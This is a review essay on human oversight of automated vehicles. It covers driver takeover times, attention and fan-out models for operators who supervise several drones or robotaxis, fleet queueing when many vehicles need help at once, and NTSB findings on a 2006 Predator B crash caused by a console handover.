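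Robotaxi assistance often resembles the nuclear case. When a car stops because it cannot interpret a worker's hand signal, its cameras, maps and collision avoidance may still be working, and the remote agent can use them. The lumberjack effect should be more dangerous when the software is confidently wrong, or when it also hands over the steering.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that people with better situation awareness tended to perform better, but the association was moderate. A display that raises awareness scores may therefore improve actual takeovers less than its designers hope.

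### Takeover time in cars

Research on car drivers grew quickly after about 2010, as manufacturers developed Level 3 systems, which let the driver do something else while the car drives. Most of these studies measure time in seconds, so they are easier to compare than experiments that use ranks, though some of their definitions differ in ways the comparisons don't show.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject. Under the international standard, takeover time runs from the car's request until the driver starts to drive manually. The time budget runs from the request until the automation disengages. If the takeover time is four seconds and the time budget is six, the driver has two seconds to spare.

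Researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some say it starts when the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button. Liang and colleagues say it starts at the first deliberate input, which experimenters usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake past 10% of its travel. Liang's group chose this definition partly because earlier studies had found that the time drivers take to get their hands ready hardly varies between situations. Grabbing the wheel is close to a reflex, so drivers do it about as quickly whether or not they understand the scene.

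Even a deliberate input is weak evidence of awareness, because a driver can brake hard without having checked what is behind and still be recorded as taking over quickly. This is more likely when the time budget is short. In the studies the review covers, people with little time responded faster but drove worse, sometimes because they overreacted, so a short takeover time can be a sign of alarm as much as of readiness.

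The measured times vary widely. In one analysis of 520 takeover cases from published research, average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and 550 metres in 19.79. In another analysis, of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, the mean was 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues warn that times from simulators and real cars can differ substantially. One possible reason is that people in manufacturers' test cars were watching the road as part of their job, while many simulator participants had been reading or watching videos.

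Averages are also a poor guide to how much time to allow, because the distributions are skewed, with a long tail of slow drivers. In one experiment in the review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. Two standard deviations above the mean is about 8 seconds, and more drivers may take longer than that in a skewed distribution than in a normal one.

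Traffic seems to matter more than a phone conversation. Körber and colleagues compared younger and older drivers at three traffic densities, with and without a call. Liang and colleagues give the mean takeover times, in seconds:

| Traffic | Younger, no call | Younger, on a call | Older, no call | Older, on a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.41 | 2.62 |
| Medium | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.25 |
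| High | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.56 |

Going from low to medium traffic added 0.6 to 1.0 seconds in every group, and going from medium to high made little further difference. Drivers had more to look at in traffic, so they probably needed the extra time to check whether the next lane was free. The call never added more than 0.4 seconds, and in one comparison drivers on a call were slightly faster.

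Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers go better as the time budget grows beyond what a driver needs, then get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. The improvement is well supported, but there is less evidence for the later decline. Some studies found only that very long budgets stopped helping, and others raised the concern that drivers would treat an early request as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that cars should predict each driver's takeover time and add a margin. This is circular, because drivers take longer when they have longer, so the takeover times measured in experiments partly reflect how much time drivers think they have.

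### Hazards and mental load

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, July 2026) examined the hazard and the driver's state of mind together in a simulator study of 38 licensed drivers with an average age of 28. The simulated car drove itself until a recorded voice asked the driver to take control. The hazard ahead was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there or a crashed vehicle that blocked the left lane.

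Before the request, drivers either had no extra task, held a conversation or did a spoken memory test in which they compared each item they heard with the one two places earlier. Each driver faced both hazards under all three conditions, making six takeovers in all.

With no extra task, drivers needed about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to deal with the crashed vehicle. They also braked harder and varied their speed more for the pedestrian. The researchers think drivers could plan a route around a stationary car at once but had to keep adjusting to a person who might move again. Neither the conversation nor the memory test significantly changed how long drivers took.

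Their measure began at the driver's first input and ended when the driver had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard, so it leaves out takeover time as Liang and colleagues define it. A driver who spent an extra two seconds working out what was happening, and then steered normally, would have scored the same as one who reacted immediately. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once a second, which is coarse for studying reactions that often take two or three seconds.

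The different manoeuvres may explain some of the gap between the hazards. A driver could avoid the crashed car by changing lanes, but has more reason to stop completely for a pedestrian standing in the road. Stopping may take longer than changing lanes, however well the driver understands the situation.

The study also doesn't show that mental load is harmless. Its estimate for the memory test ranges from 2.4 seconds faster to 2.5 seconds slower, and a 2.5-second delay would be nearly as long as the average takeover in the literature. It is safer to conclude that the type of hazard had a much bigger effect than the extra tasks did.

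Oddly, drivers rated the takeover as less mentally demanding, frustrating and effortful with the memory test than with no task. They also had fewer of the small changes in skin conductance that normally accompany arousal, with about two in the memory-test condition with the pedestrian, compared with nearly five when they had no task.

Azimi and colleagues suggest that passive monitoring is itself demanding, because the driver has to stay ready for an emergency without anything definite to do. If so, a modest task might help people who monitor automation, as Bainbridge's point about frequent alarms would also imply. Azimi and colleagues also suggest that drivers may have neglected the extra tasks and watched the road instead, in which case the experiment never imposed much mental load.

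### From the driver's seat to a remote desk

The robot-arm experiments come closest to remote operation, but their participants worked with the arm from the start. None of these experiments measured how many seconds of video an operator needs to understand a scene that is already under way when they join. The seated drivers saw the road directly, could turn their heads, and already knew which way the car was facing.

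Azimi's drivers could watch the hazard approach in every condition, because both extra tasks were spoken. Comparing the conditions therefore gives little evidence of what an agent loses by missing the previous half minute. A driver who looks up from reading is a better comparison. In the experiment with older readers, younger drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average in light traffic, longer than the times in Körber's light traffic. But the readers were also in less urgent situations, so not having watched the road cannot explain the whole difference.

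For an agent who joins a stopped robotaxi, these figures are better read as a lower limit than as an estimate because, as in the tram example, the agent first has to notice the request, connect to the car and search the cameras. A company that gave its agents the 2.72 seconds typical of the published studies would be allowing time for only the last part of their job.

Latency also adds to the delay. If it totalled 0.3 seconds for the video and the command (an invented figure), it would add about a tenth to a takeover time of 2.72 seconds, which is tolerable in most situations. But during the manoeuvre, the same latency delays every correction. Azimi's results suggest that this would matter most with moving hazards, because drivers facing them kept adjusting their speed for longer. For a parked car or a row of cones, an operator might be able to choose a path once and let the software follow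 it.

Professionals may notice trouble sooner than students because they know the system better, or later because they have more experience of it working well. Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation*, describe a ship simulator study in which cadets had to notice that the autopilot had failed. The cadets' trust in automation was not clearly related to how quickly they noticed, and the cadet with the highest trust was the fastest. This small result is evidence against the idea that trust always makes people complacent. Of the 74 studies they reviewed, 41 concerned roads, 21 aviation, 9 ships and 3 railways. The review excluded military transport, which includes much of the work of drone pilots.

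Participants in experiments usually know that something will go wrong, or find out the first time it does. Azimi's drivers, for example, can hardly have been surprised by their sixth takeover request. Drivers who don't expect a failure can do much worse. In a test-vehicle experiment that Papadimitriou and colleagues describe, drivers used highly but not fully reliable automation until it led them into a conflict, and 28% of them crashed, mainly because they trusted the car. An analysis of automated cars being tested in California found that reaction times increased with the distance travelled, which is consistent with growing trust.

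Those results apply more to a drone pilot who watches a reliable vehicle for hours than to a robotaxi agent, who expects a problem on every call. The agent is more likely to be surprised later, when the car accepts a path and then does something unexpected.

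## How many vehicles and data streams one operator can handle

A remote agent who has drawn a path for a robotaxi may already be helping another car when the robotaxi does something odd with that path. Remote operation saves labour only if one person can look after several vehicles, and companies and armed forces have long wanted to know how many. Researchers have modelled the limit for displays, vehicles and whole fleets. The models treat the operator's attention as a limited amount of time, which makes the calculations easy but usually leads the models to overestimate how much one operator can handle.

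### Watching several displays

The psychologist John Senders began studying how people divide their attention among instruments in the 1950s. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, assumed that attention is a single channel, so a person deals with one source of information at a time but may switch between sources so quickly that they seem to be watching all of them.

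How often an operator has to look at a display depends on how fast the display changes. Engineers measure this speed by the signal's bandwidth, W, which is the highest frequency it contains. According to a theorem from communications engineering, reconstructing the signal requires at least 2W samples a second. A needle that swings back and forth at most once every ten seconds has a bandwidth of 0.1 hertz (cycles per second), so the operator has to look at it at least every five seconds.

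Senders and colleagues assumed that each look takes longer when there is more information to take in:

D = K × log₂(A / E) + C

D is the length of a look, A is the typical size of the signal's swings, E is the error the observer can tolerate, K is the time needed to absorb one bit of information, and C is the time it takes to move the eyes and settle. One display takes 2W × D of the observer's time, and the total demand is the sum over all displays.

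Suppose ten displays each have a bandwidth of 0.1 hertz and each look takes 0.4 seconds. The observer must look at each display 0.2 times a second, which takes 8% of their time, so all ten take 80%. Thirteen displays would take 104%, so the observer would have to miss something.

In this model, speed raises demand more than precision does. If the needles moved twice as fast, the demand of the ten displays would double from 80% to 160%. If the observer instead had to read them twice as accurately, each look would take only K longer. With K at an invented 0.05 seconds, the total would rise to 90%.

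An observer at 80% can already miss things, because two displays may need checking at the same moment and one then has to wait. Senders and colleagues proposed using queueing theory to estimate how often this happens. They also pointed out that most real observers only check whether a signal is within limits, which can take fewer looks than reconstructing it.

In Senders's first test, only five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. For each extra hertz of bandwidth, they looked at a dial 2.44 more times a second, not far from the predicted 2. In later experiments, five high school students watched six dials, and the figure fell to 0.61. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated the six-dial version with 86 university students and a modern eye tracker and got a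 similar figure, between 0.61 and 0.68.

The six dials had a combined bandwidth of 1.2 hertz, so the theory requires 2.4 looks a second. At 0.4 seconds a look, that would take up 96% of the students' time. They managed about two looks a second and spread them too evenly. They looked at the fastest dial about once every two seconds, when it needed a look nearly every second, and at the slowest every four or five seconds, when every 17 would have been enough.

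They pressed the key within half a second of only about half the crossings. They did worst on the slowest dial, catching 31% of its crossings, perhaps because a slow pointer makes the exact moment of crossing hard to judge. Yet they looked at that dial far more often than the theory requires, so counting looks is a poor way to tell what an operator has noticed.

The students were also two to three times as likely to be looking at a pointer near its threshold as at one 45 degrees away. They used what they had seen to decide where to look next, which the simple model leaves out. They also caught slightly more crossings when the fast dials were close together in the middle (53%) than in the arrangement that required the longest eye movements (48%).

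Video is harder to fit into this model than a dial is. A single camera view contains many signals at once, and it can change without warning, as when a child runs out from behind a van. The model is more useful for comparisons. For example, one moving car can demand more looking than several parked ones, so a limit on the number of screens per operator means little unless it accounts for what the screens show. The model also fits operators who watch several moving vehicles better than it fits those who wait for an alert.

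### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the vehicle rather than the display. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. The number of robots that one operator can keep going is the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

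If a car can drive for five minutes and then needs one minute of help, fan-out is six. While the operator helps one car, the other five are driving.

Interaction time is easy to underestimate because most of it is thinking, and nobody can see exactly when an operator starts thinking about a car. Suppose the one minute covers only the commands, and the operator also needs 40 seconds to work out where the car is and what is around it. The interaction then takes 100 seconds, and fan-out falls from six to four.

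Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, count this re-orientation as part of interaction time. They then add a separate term for the time a vehicle spends waiting for attention:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. If these waits averaged 40 seconds, one operator could handle four vehicles instead of six.

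Olsen and Goodrich acknowledge that neglect time and interaction time affect each other. A robot that reasons from detailed logical instructions might work alone for hours, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator gains nothing. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, but the robot may also get less done. Operators who distrust a robot step in before it needs them. Every extra robot gives the operator more to remember, so interaction time tends to grow with the number of robots. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues add in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) that the formula assumes an operator who moves from robot to robot in an orderly way and never has to deal with a false alarm.

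Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring fan-out directly, giving someone more robots than one person can use and counting how many are working at any moment. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood then use the equation to calculate interaction effort from the measured fan-out. That is a sensible way to compare two control screens, but it doesn't test the equation, because some value of interaction effort will fit any result.

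Cummings and Mitchell tested their version with 12 people, nine of whom had flown aircraft. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. They changed routes when threats appeared, kept the drones on schedule and, in most versions, armed and fired the weapons, but they did not steer. Each did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

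Three people used each of four versions of the scheduling display. The simplest was a table of times, and the second showed the same information as a coloured timeline. The third also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended changes to the schedule. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

Vehicles waited an average of 264 seconds for operators to notice problems, compared with 35 seconds in the queue and 82 seconds while the operator worked on a solution. When Cummings and Mitchell added these waits to the formula for the busier session, the predicted number of vehicles one operator could handle fell by 36% with the veto version and by as much as 67% with the others.

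The version with recommendations is a good example of clumsy automation. Its purpose was to smooth out busy periods, but its users became absorbed in perfecting the future schedule and neglected drones that needed immediate attention. In the busy session, problems waited longer in the queue than with the plain timeline or the veto version.

These percentages have large caveats. Only three people used each version. Everyone had four drones, so the experiment shows a fall in calculated capacity but did not test whether people could handle the number of drones the formula gave. Cummings and Mitchell also classed a problem as unnoticed when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, so they would have included time an operator spent silently working out what to do. Even so, the unnoticed time was so much longer than the queueing time that a planner who counts only how long each task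 takes is probably leaving out the biggest delay.

They could not separate re-orientation from the rest of the interaction either, because a mouse click shows which drone someone has selected but not when they have understood its situation. An experiment by Kaber, Wright and Sheik-Nainar gives a hint of how re-orientation affects operators. Its 32 participants worked on simulated underwater mine disposal, and their awareness was always lower just after the automation changed mode than just before.

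### When a whole fleet needs help

A company can pool its operators so that whoever is free takes the next request. In an invented example, 50 operators serve a fleet of 800 vehicles, and each request takes one minute. On an ordinary day, each vehicle drives for two hours before it needs help, so the fleet produces between six and seven requests a minute. The team could handle 50 a minute, so operators are busy about 13% of the time and hardly any vehicle has to wait.

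Now suppose something happens that makes each vehicle need help after only five minutes of driving. The 50 operators, working flat out, still complete 50 requests a minute, so each of the 800 vehicles gets help once every 800 / 50 = 16 minutes. It spends five of those minutes driving and one being helped, so the average wait is

800 / 50 − 5 − 1 = 10 minutes

With 50 vehicles leaving the queue every minute after a ten-minute wait, about 500 vehicles are standing still at any time.

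| Driving time between requests | How busy operators are | Average wait | Vehicles waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 13% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 30 minutes | 52% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 10 minutes | 100% | 5 minutes | 250 |
| 5 minutes | 100% | 10 minutes | 500 |

Each operator has 16 vehicles and can keep them all going only if each one drives for at least about 15 minutes between requests for help. With one minute of help per request, that gives a fan-out of exactly 16. If vehicles drive for only five minutes, fan-out drops to six, so 50 operators can keep 300 vehicles going and the other 500 have to wait.

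A jump like this happens only when requests are correlated. If each vehicle gets stuck for its own reasons, busy and quiet moments largely cancel out across a fleet of 800, and even 15 requests in one minute would be unusual. But a storm, a faulty map update or a power cut can affect every vehicle at once, as happened to Waymo's robotaxis during a blackout in San Francisco. A manager who estimates staffing from months of ordinary days will see operators with plenty of spare time and no sign of this risk.

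If every driving car is equally likely to need help at any moment, about 300 would be waiting for an operator five minutes after the change. Once conditions returned to normal, the team would need about 11 minutes to clear a queue of 500.

In practice the numbers would probably be worse, because the model assumes that operators work as fast in a crisis as on a quiet day. If each request took two minutes, the average wait would rise to 25 minutes and 625 vehicles would be stopped. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. This fleet's operators would reach that level when vehicles drove for about 22 minutes between requests, well before the table shows a queue.

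An average wait also doesn't distinguish vehicles that can safely wait from those that can't, such as the robotaxi on the tram track. Operators could take urgent cases first, but only if the alerts identified them as urgent, and the robotaxi's alert did not.

### Experiments with more vehicles

The models predict that adding vehicles will sooner or later make things worse. Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton (2012), in *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review*, collected experiments on this for Canada's defence department. In general, more vehicles meant a higher workload and lower awareness, but the effect on performance was inconsistent. Seven of the experiments they describe show how mixed the results are:

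| Task | Participants | Vehicles per person | Effect of adding vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying targets with simulated drones | 12 | 1, 2 or 4 | Handled a smaller share of events, with no clear change in mission efficiency |
| Checking target images from simulated drones | 60 | 1, 2 or 4 | No clear change from one to two; slower and less accurate with four than with two |
| Finding tanks with simulated drones | 42 | 2 or 4 | Slower and less accurate, and drones stood idle for longer |
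| Sending real ground robots to inspection points | 12 | 1, 2 or 3 | Reached more points with two than with one; a third added nothing |
| Moving ground robots to a goal | 12 | 1, 2 or 4 | Fewer tasks finished and more errors with four than with one |
| Monitoring simulated ground robots | 24 | 1, 2 or 4 | Slower and less accurate |
| Aiming sensors and classifying targets | 16 | 1, 3 or 5 | No comparable fall in performance |

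Some of the disagreement arises because the experimenters measured different things. Operators used each of the real inspection robots less efficiently when they had two, but the two robots together reached more points. If adding a second vehicle makes both 30% less productive, the pair still does 1.4 times the work of one vehicle alone. A search party benefits because it needs the most total work done, but a robotaxi passenger is worse off because only their own car matters to them.

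Operators could often manage two vehicles. People who moved robots to a goal rated the workload of two no higher than that of one, and those who checked target images were about as fast and accurate with two drones as with one. Operators usually had trouble with four vehicles. These thresholds depend heavily on the tasks and on automation from 2011 or earlier, so they don't show how many robotaxis a person can assist today.

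Riley and Strater provide the clearest case of extra work not reducing performance. They had 20 people guide real robots through a maze. Everyone drove one robot by hand. Some also had a second robot, which they either drove by hand, let navigate by itself or directed only at junctions. The people who gave directions at junctions reported more mental work than those with a single robot, but they navigated at least as well. They also did better than people whose second robot needed no directions.

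This fits Endsley's theory of passive processing. An operator who answers a robot's question at each junction stays up to date, but may not notice when a robot that never asks goes wrong. The fan-out formula can mislead designers because it would favour the fully autonomous robot, which has the longest neglect time. However, the participants had to drive the first robot throughout, and a well-timed question may simply have been a better reminder of the second one.

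The effect of each extra vehicle also depends on how the operator and the automation share the work. In the target identification experiment, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control with systems that asked for approval and systems that acted unless the operator objected. Manual control gave the lowest workload with one drone and the highest with four. The systems that asked for approval produced the best mission efficiency overall. A company that chose its control scheme from trials with a single vehicle could therefore choose the wrong one for operators who handle several.

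Nearly all this evidence comes from simulators and laboratories, but *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) reports on real drone flights between hospitals, cancer centres and test ranges in upstate New York. It compares levels of autonomy, not numbers of vehicles. With more autonomy, the drones flew for longer and kept closer to their planned waypoints, but they flew more slowly. The study found few differences in how well the pilots kept the aircraft on track or understood the situation. However, the sample was small and the pilots were similar to one another, so the study could easily have missed a real loss of awareness. Such a loss would matter for fan-out, because more autonomy helps one pilot manage several drones only if that pilot can still step in quickly.

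NASA has studied much larger aircraft. In *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, Wolter and Davikoff report on discussions held in May 2022 with 13 experts: six air traffic controllers, three airline or other commercial pilots, three drone pilots and a dispatcher. The experts worked through 25 scenarios with uncrewed cargo aircraft and considered having one pilot for two aircraft, one for five, and two pilots sharing five.

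When a pilot had too much to do, the experts generally wanted that pilot to keep the aircraft in trouble and hand over a healthy one. A colleague would need longer to understand the troubled flight, and there might not be time. They made an exception for busy airspace, because a healthy aircraft on approach to a major airport may be harder to hand over than a faulty one cruising far from traffic.

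Handing over an aircraft takes work too, and in this scheme a pilot has to do it when already overloaded. The experts suggested letting the new pilot watch the flight for a while first, which would help with what Bainbridge called working storage. They did not agree on making this routine, because two people would be following one aircraft, leaving each able to look after fewer. Nobody measured how well any of these arrangements worked, but the exercise does show that the number of aircraft per pilot depends partly on whether anyone else has the capacity to take one.

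### Sensor data, alarms and advice

Even one vehicle can produce more data than its operator can follow. Military drone crews may have to watch video while they read text messages and listen to several people on the radio, as a Predator crew did before a mistaken air strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010.

Automating the flying doesn't necessarily leave operators enough attention for the video. Bray-Miners and colleagues describe experiments in which Wickens and Dixon gave people one or two simulated drones. When people had one drone, a perfectly reliable autopilot helped them with every task. When they had two, it did not help them spot unexpected targets along the route, and they could not search effectively while the drones were flying. Senders's assumption that people have a single channel of attention fitted the results well when all the information was visual, but less well when some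 of it was sound. This suggests that people can take in a little more if the information isn't all visual.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared watching a self-driving car with watching a drone. Eighteen people saw one vehicle at a time through four camera views. Up to three other vehicles then closed in on it at 15 metres a second. Hazards could come from eight places around the car, all at ground level, and from 14 places around the drone, at three heights.

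Participants found the drone harder than the car. With cameras alone, they rated their workload at an average of 5.4 for the drone and 4.7 for the car. Their awareness score was 16.0 for the drone and 21.3 for the car.

The drop in awareness is less alarming than it looks, because it mainly reflects people's reports that the drone was harder to monitor, which their workload ratings had already shown. The awareness score adds ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracts ratings of how demanding the situation was. Higher demand alone lowered the drone score by 5.6 points, more than the whole difference. Understanding fell by 2.1 points, while available attention rose by 2.4. Wang and colleagues analysed these ratings rather than how accurately people located the hazards. They found that a more complicated scene adds work, but they did not test how many scenes a person can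 watch, because the number of vehicles and camera views never changed.

A vest that vibrated to show the direction of hazards improved the awareness ratings without adding to workload. Like the speech and sounds in Wickens and Dixon's experiments, it gave people information they didn't have to look at.

Alarms are the usual way to avoid constant watching, but unreliable alarms add to the operator's work. When there were too many false alarms, people in Wickens and Dixon's experiments stopped believing the alarms and carried on with what they were doing. They also came to depend on the alarms, and overlooked targets and faults that had not set one off. In the tank-finding experiment, people with no automated alerts slowed down most when they went from two drones to four. Among people with alerts, those whose alerts gave false alarms slowed down most, although these differences were only trends.

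Designers can reduce the work further by having the computer recommend what to do. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues that shows a drawback of this approach. Participants had to choose which friendly unit should engage the most dangerous enemy unit. A computer either listed the relevant facts or recommended choices, and it was right 80% or 60% of the time.

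Correct recommendations made people faster and more accurate. When a recommendation was wrong, accuracy fell sharply, whether the computer ranked every option, picked three or chose one. Wrong information did much less harm when the computer only listed facts, because people still weighed the options themselves.

A wrong recommendation did more harm when the computer was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. This is direct evidence for part of Endsley's automation conundrum, since only the computer's reliability changed. It does not show that the more reliable computer led to more mistakes overall, because its advice was wrong half as often.

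Parasuraman and colleagues recommend automating the collection and analysis of information as far as possible, but leaving people a real part in decisions unless the computer is almost never wrong. Giving people that part limits how many vehicles one operator can handle. An operator who approves a robotaxi's proposed path in five seconds can serve many more cars than one who spends 30 seconds comparing paths, but is more likely to approve a bad path.

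### Too little and too much work in one shift

Most capacity models are about overload. Senders and colleagues said their model was meant for an operator at peak load, and that the underloaded case was harder to analyse and often mattered less in practice. Overload and underload are hard to separate for a remote operator. Wang and colleagues point out that operators' attention drifts during long routine monitoring, and then they suddenly need all of it when a rare hazard appears.

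Averaging workload over the whole shift hides both problems. An operator who is 5% busy for seven hours and fully occupied for one has an average workload of about 17%, which looks comfortable.

Hiring enough operators for the worst hour leaves each of them with less to do the rest of the time. To avoid a growing queue when every vehicle needs help after five minutes, the imaginary fleet would need 134 operators instead of 50. On an ordinary day they would be busy about 5% of the time, with each getting about one request every 20 minutes. If Bainbridge is right about practice, they would also be less ready for the surge they were hired to handle.

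Giving each operator more vehicles keeps them busier on ordinary days but leaves less room for a surge in work. NASA's experts considered keeping standby pilots to take over aircraft in an emergency, but the idea got little support because paying people to wait defeats the purpose of having one pilot look after several aircraft. They preferred to spot trouble early, for example by having dispatchers warn pilots about bad weather or a closed runway so that the pilots could hand over an aircraft before becoming overloaded. This works for a storm forecast an hour ahead, but not for something that comes without warning, such as a power cut.

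## Accident investigations of remotely piloted aircraft

In April 2006, a screen that froze without warning led to the loss of a large drone in Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, had never before examined the crash of an uncrewed aircraft (NTSB, 2007).

Investigators work backwards from a wreck. They learn more about a single handover than most experimenters do, sometimes down to the second, but they rarely find out how many similar handovers went well.

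### A console switch near Nogales

The drone was a Predator B with a wingspan of 20 metres. US Customs and Border Protection owned it and used it to watch the Mexican border, and its manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilot. The control station, at an airfield in Sierra Vista, had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the drone from one, and a Border Patrol agent aimed its camera from the other.

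The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes a lever on both consoles whose function depended on which console was flying the drone. For the pilot, the forward position kept fuel flowing to the engine and the middle position cut it off. For the camera operator, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and the middle position locked the iris. Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, so the engine would stop if their console took control of the drone with the lever still there.

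The consoles often froze. A log in the control station listed 16 lockups since the previous December, but not their causes. Before this flight, the main console would not connect to the drone, so a technician swapped the processor cards between the two consoles, on the advice of the manufacturer's support staff. Both consoles then worked, and the drone took off. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to Customs objects that such a swap may simply move the fault into the backup console.

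At 3 a.m. the pilot began a second turn at the controls. Some time in the next half hour, the lower screen went blank, came back and then stopped updating. The pilot decided to switch to the second console. The checklist called for a pilot in each seat and for the levers on the second console to match those on the first. The technician should have filled in as co-pilot. Instead, the agent left the control station and the pilot moved across alone, without the checklist. The pilot later told investigators about being in a hurry.

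The control station recorded what happened next:

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 3:32:58 | The engine lever is in the stop position |
| 3:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears on the lower display |
| 3:33:15 | The camera video stops |
| 3:33:48 | A speed warning appears |
| 3:34:11 | The drone begins a left turn |
| 3:35:03 | The station loses all data and video |

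The pilot had at least two minutes between the warning and the loss of contact, much longer than the time budgets in the car experiments. The NTSB concluded that a pilot who quickly recognised the problem should have been able to restart the engine. But the second console's main display did not show engine data, because camera operators don't need them. The lower display showed the warning among several others, in no order of urgency. An alarm also sounded, but every fault had the same tone, and the technician thought it meant the satellite link had failed.

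The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but could not tell why. According to the technician, the pilot said that the second console had frozen as well, though the recorded data later showed that it was working. The technician then switched off the ground transmitter to make the drone follow its lost-link procedure, in which it climbs and flies a stored route until someone reconnects. This would have been a reasonable response if both consoles had frozen, but it was a bad one because the engine had stopped and the drone could not climb. The drone had also already shut down its satellite link to save the battery. It glided until hills or the horizon blocked the radio signal, then hit the ground within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt.

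The pilot had meanwhile phoned an instructor in a building across the airfield. The instructor arrived shortly after the transmitter went off and saw that the levers were in the wrong positions.

Air traffic controllers could do little to help. The drone had also shut down its transponder, the device that reports an aircraft's identity and height to radar. The pilot told the controllers at about 3:40 that the link was lost, but not which route the drone would follow. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the FAA adds that Customs routinely changed the route without telling the controllers. The controllers expected the drone to fly home, as it had after earlier failures, and a supervisor waited about 45 minutes for news that it had landed. For nearly three hours, the controllers responsible for the airspace did not know where it was.

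The NTSB did not sort these errors into timing, execution and communication, but most of them fit:

| Error | Kind |
|---|---|
| The pilot switched consoles before going through the checklist | Timing (too soon) |
| The lever on the second console was in the stop position | Execution |
| The pilot did not ask the technician to act as co-pilot | Communication |
| The alarm did not identify the engine failure | Communication |
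| The crew did not recognise the engine failure while they still had a link | Timing (too late) |
| The pilot did not give the controllers the route or declare an emergency | Communication |
| Customs did not tell the controllers about changes to the route | Communication |

Switching off the transmitter is harder to label, because the crew did what they meant to do but had misdiagnosed the problem. They probably did not need to hurry. The autopilot was holding the drone's height, speed and heading when the screen froze, so a pilot who spent a minute on the checklist would probably still have had a working aircraft.

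The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no such lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. Training records showed that the pilot had not completed the modules on handovers. Bainbridge's theory of fading skill explains little here, because the pilot had probably never learned this skill. A trainee official at Customs had verbally approved the pilot, on condition that an instructor was in the control station. The NTSB named the instructor's absence and the skipped checklist as parts of the probable cause. It did not list fatigue, although the pilot was more than eight hours into a ten-hour shift in the middle of the night.

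The NTSB issued 22 recommendations, 17 to Customs and five to the FAA. It wanted Customs to have General Atomics prevent accidental engine shutdowns, make the warnings distinct, and rank them by urgency. It also asked for a way to restart the engine without a direct radio link, emergency power for the transponder, better training for emergencies, and regular meetings between drone pilots and controllers. It asked Customs to find out why the consoles kept freezing, which was still unknown.

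A design change proposed after the crash would prevent pilots from switching consoles while the levers are in different positions. It would have saved the drone even with an untrained pilot in a hurry, but the NTSB could not assess it because Customs and General Atomics had not released the details. The board also wanted a backup pilot, or someone equally useful, to be readily available during every flight. It reasoned that one pilot could manage routine flights but might quickly be overloaded in an emergency. Requiring a backup would make it harder to save labour by giving each pilot several aircraft.

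### Other transfers between control stations

An almost identical failure had happened 21 months earlier. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006), a review for the FAA, describes a test flight of an Altair, a close relative of the Predator B. One console failed, the crew moved control to the other, and the engine stopped, apparently because a fuel switch was in the wrong position. The pilot used a checklist to restart the engine and climbed back to the original height. The account is weak evidence that the checklist led to the better outcome, because it comes from a personal communication and gives few details about what the crew could see.

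Two accidents with the US Army's Hunter drone also began with a setting that the person taking over did not know about. Hunters use an external pilot, who stands near the runway and steers by sight, and an internal pilot, who flies from a control station. In one accident, a maintenance worker had turned off the autopilot and forgotten to turn it back on. The external pilot took off by hand and never needed the autopilot. The internal pilot, who controlled the aircraft mainly by setting its heading, speed and height, then took over and did not notice that the aircraft was descending until it was too late. In the other accident, an external pilot took control from a colleague during training without finishing the checks, and missed a switch in the wrong position.

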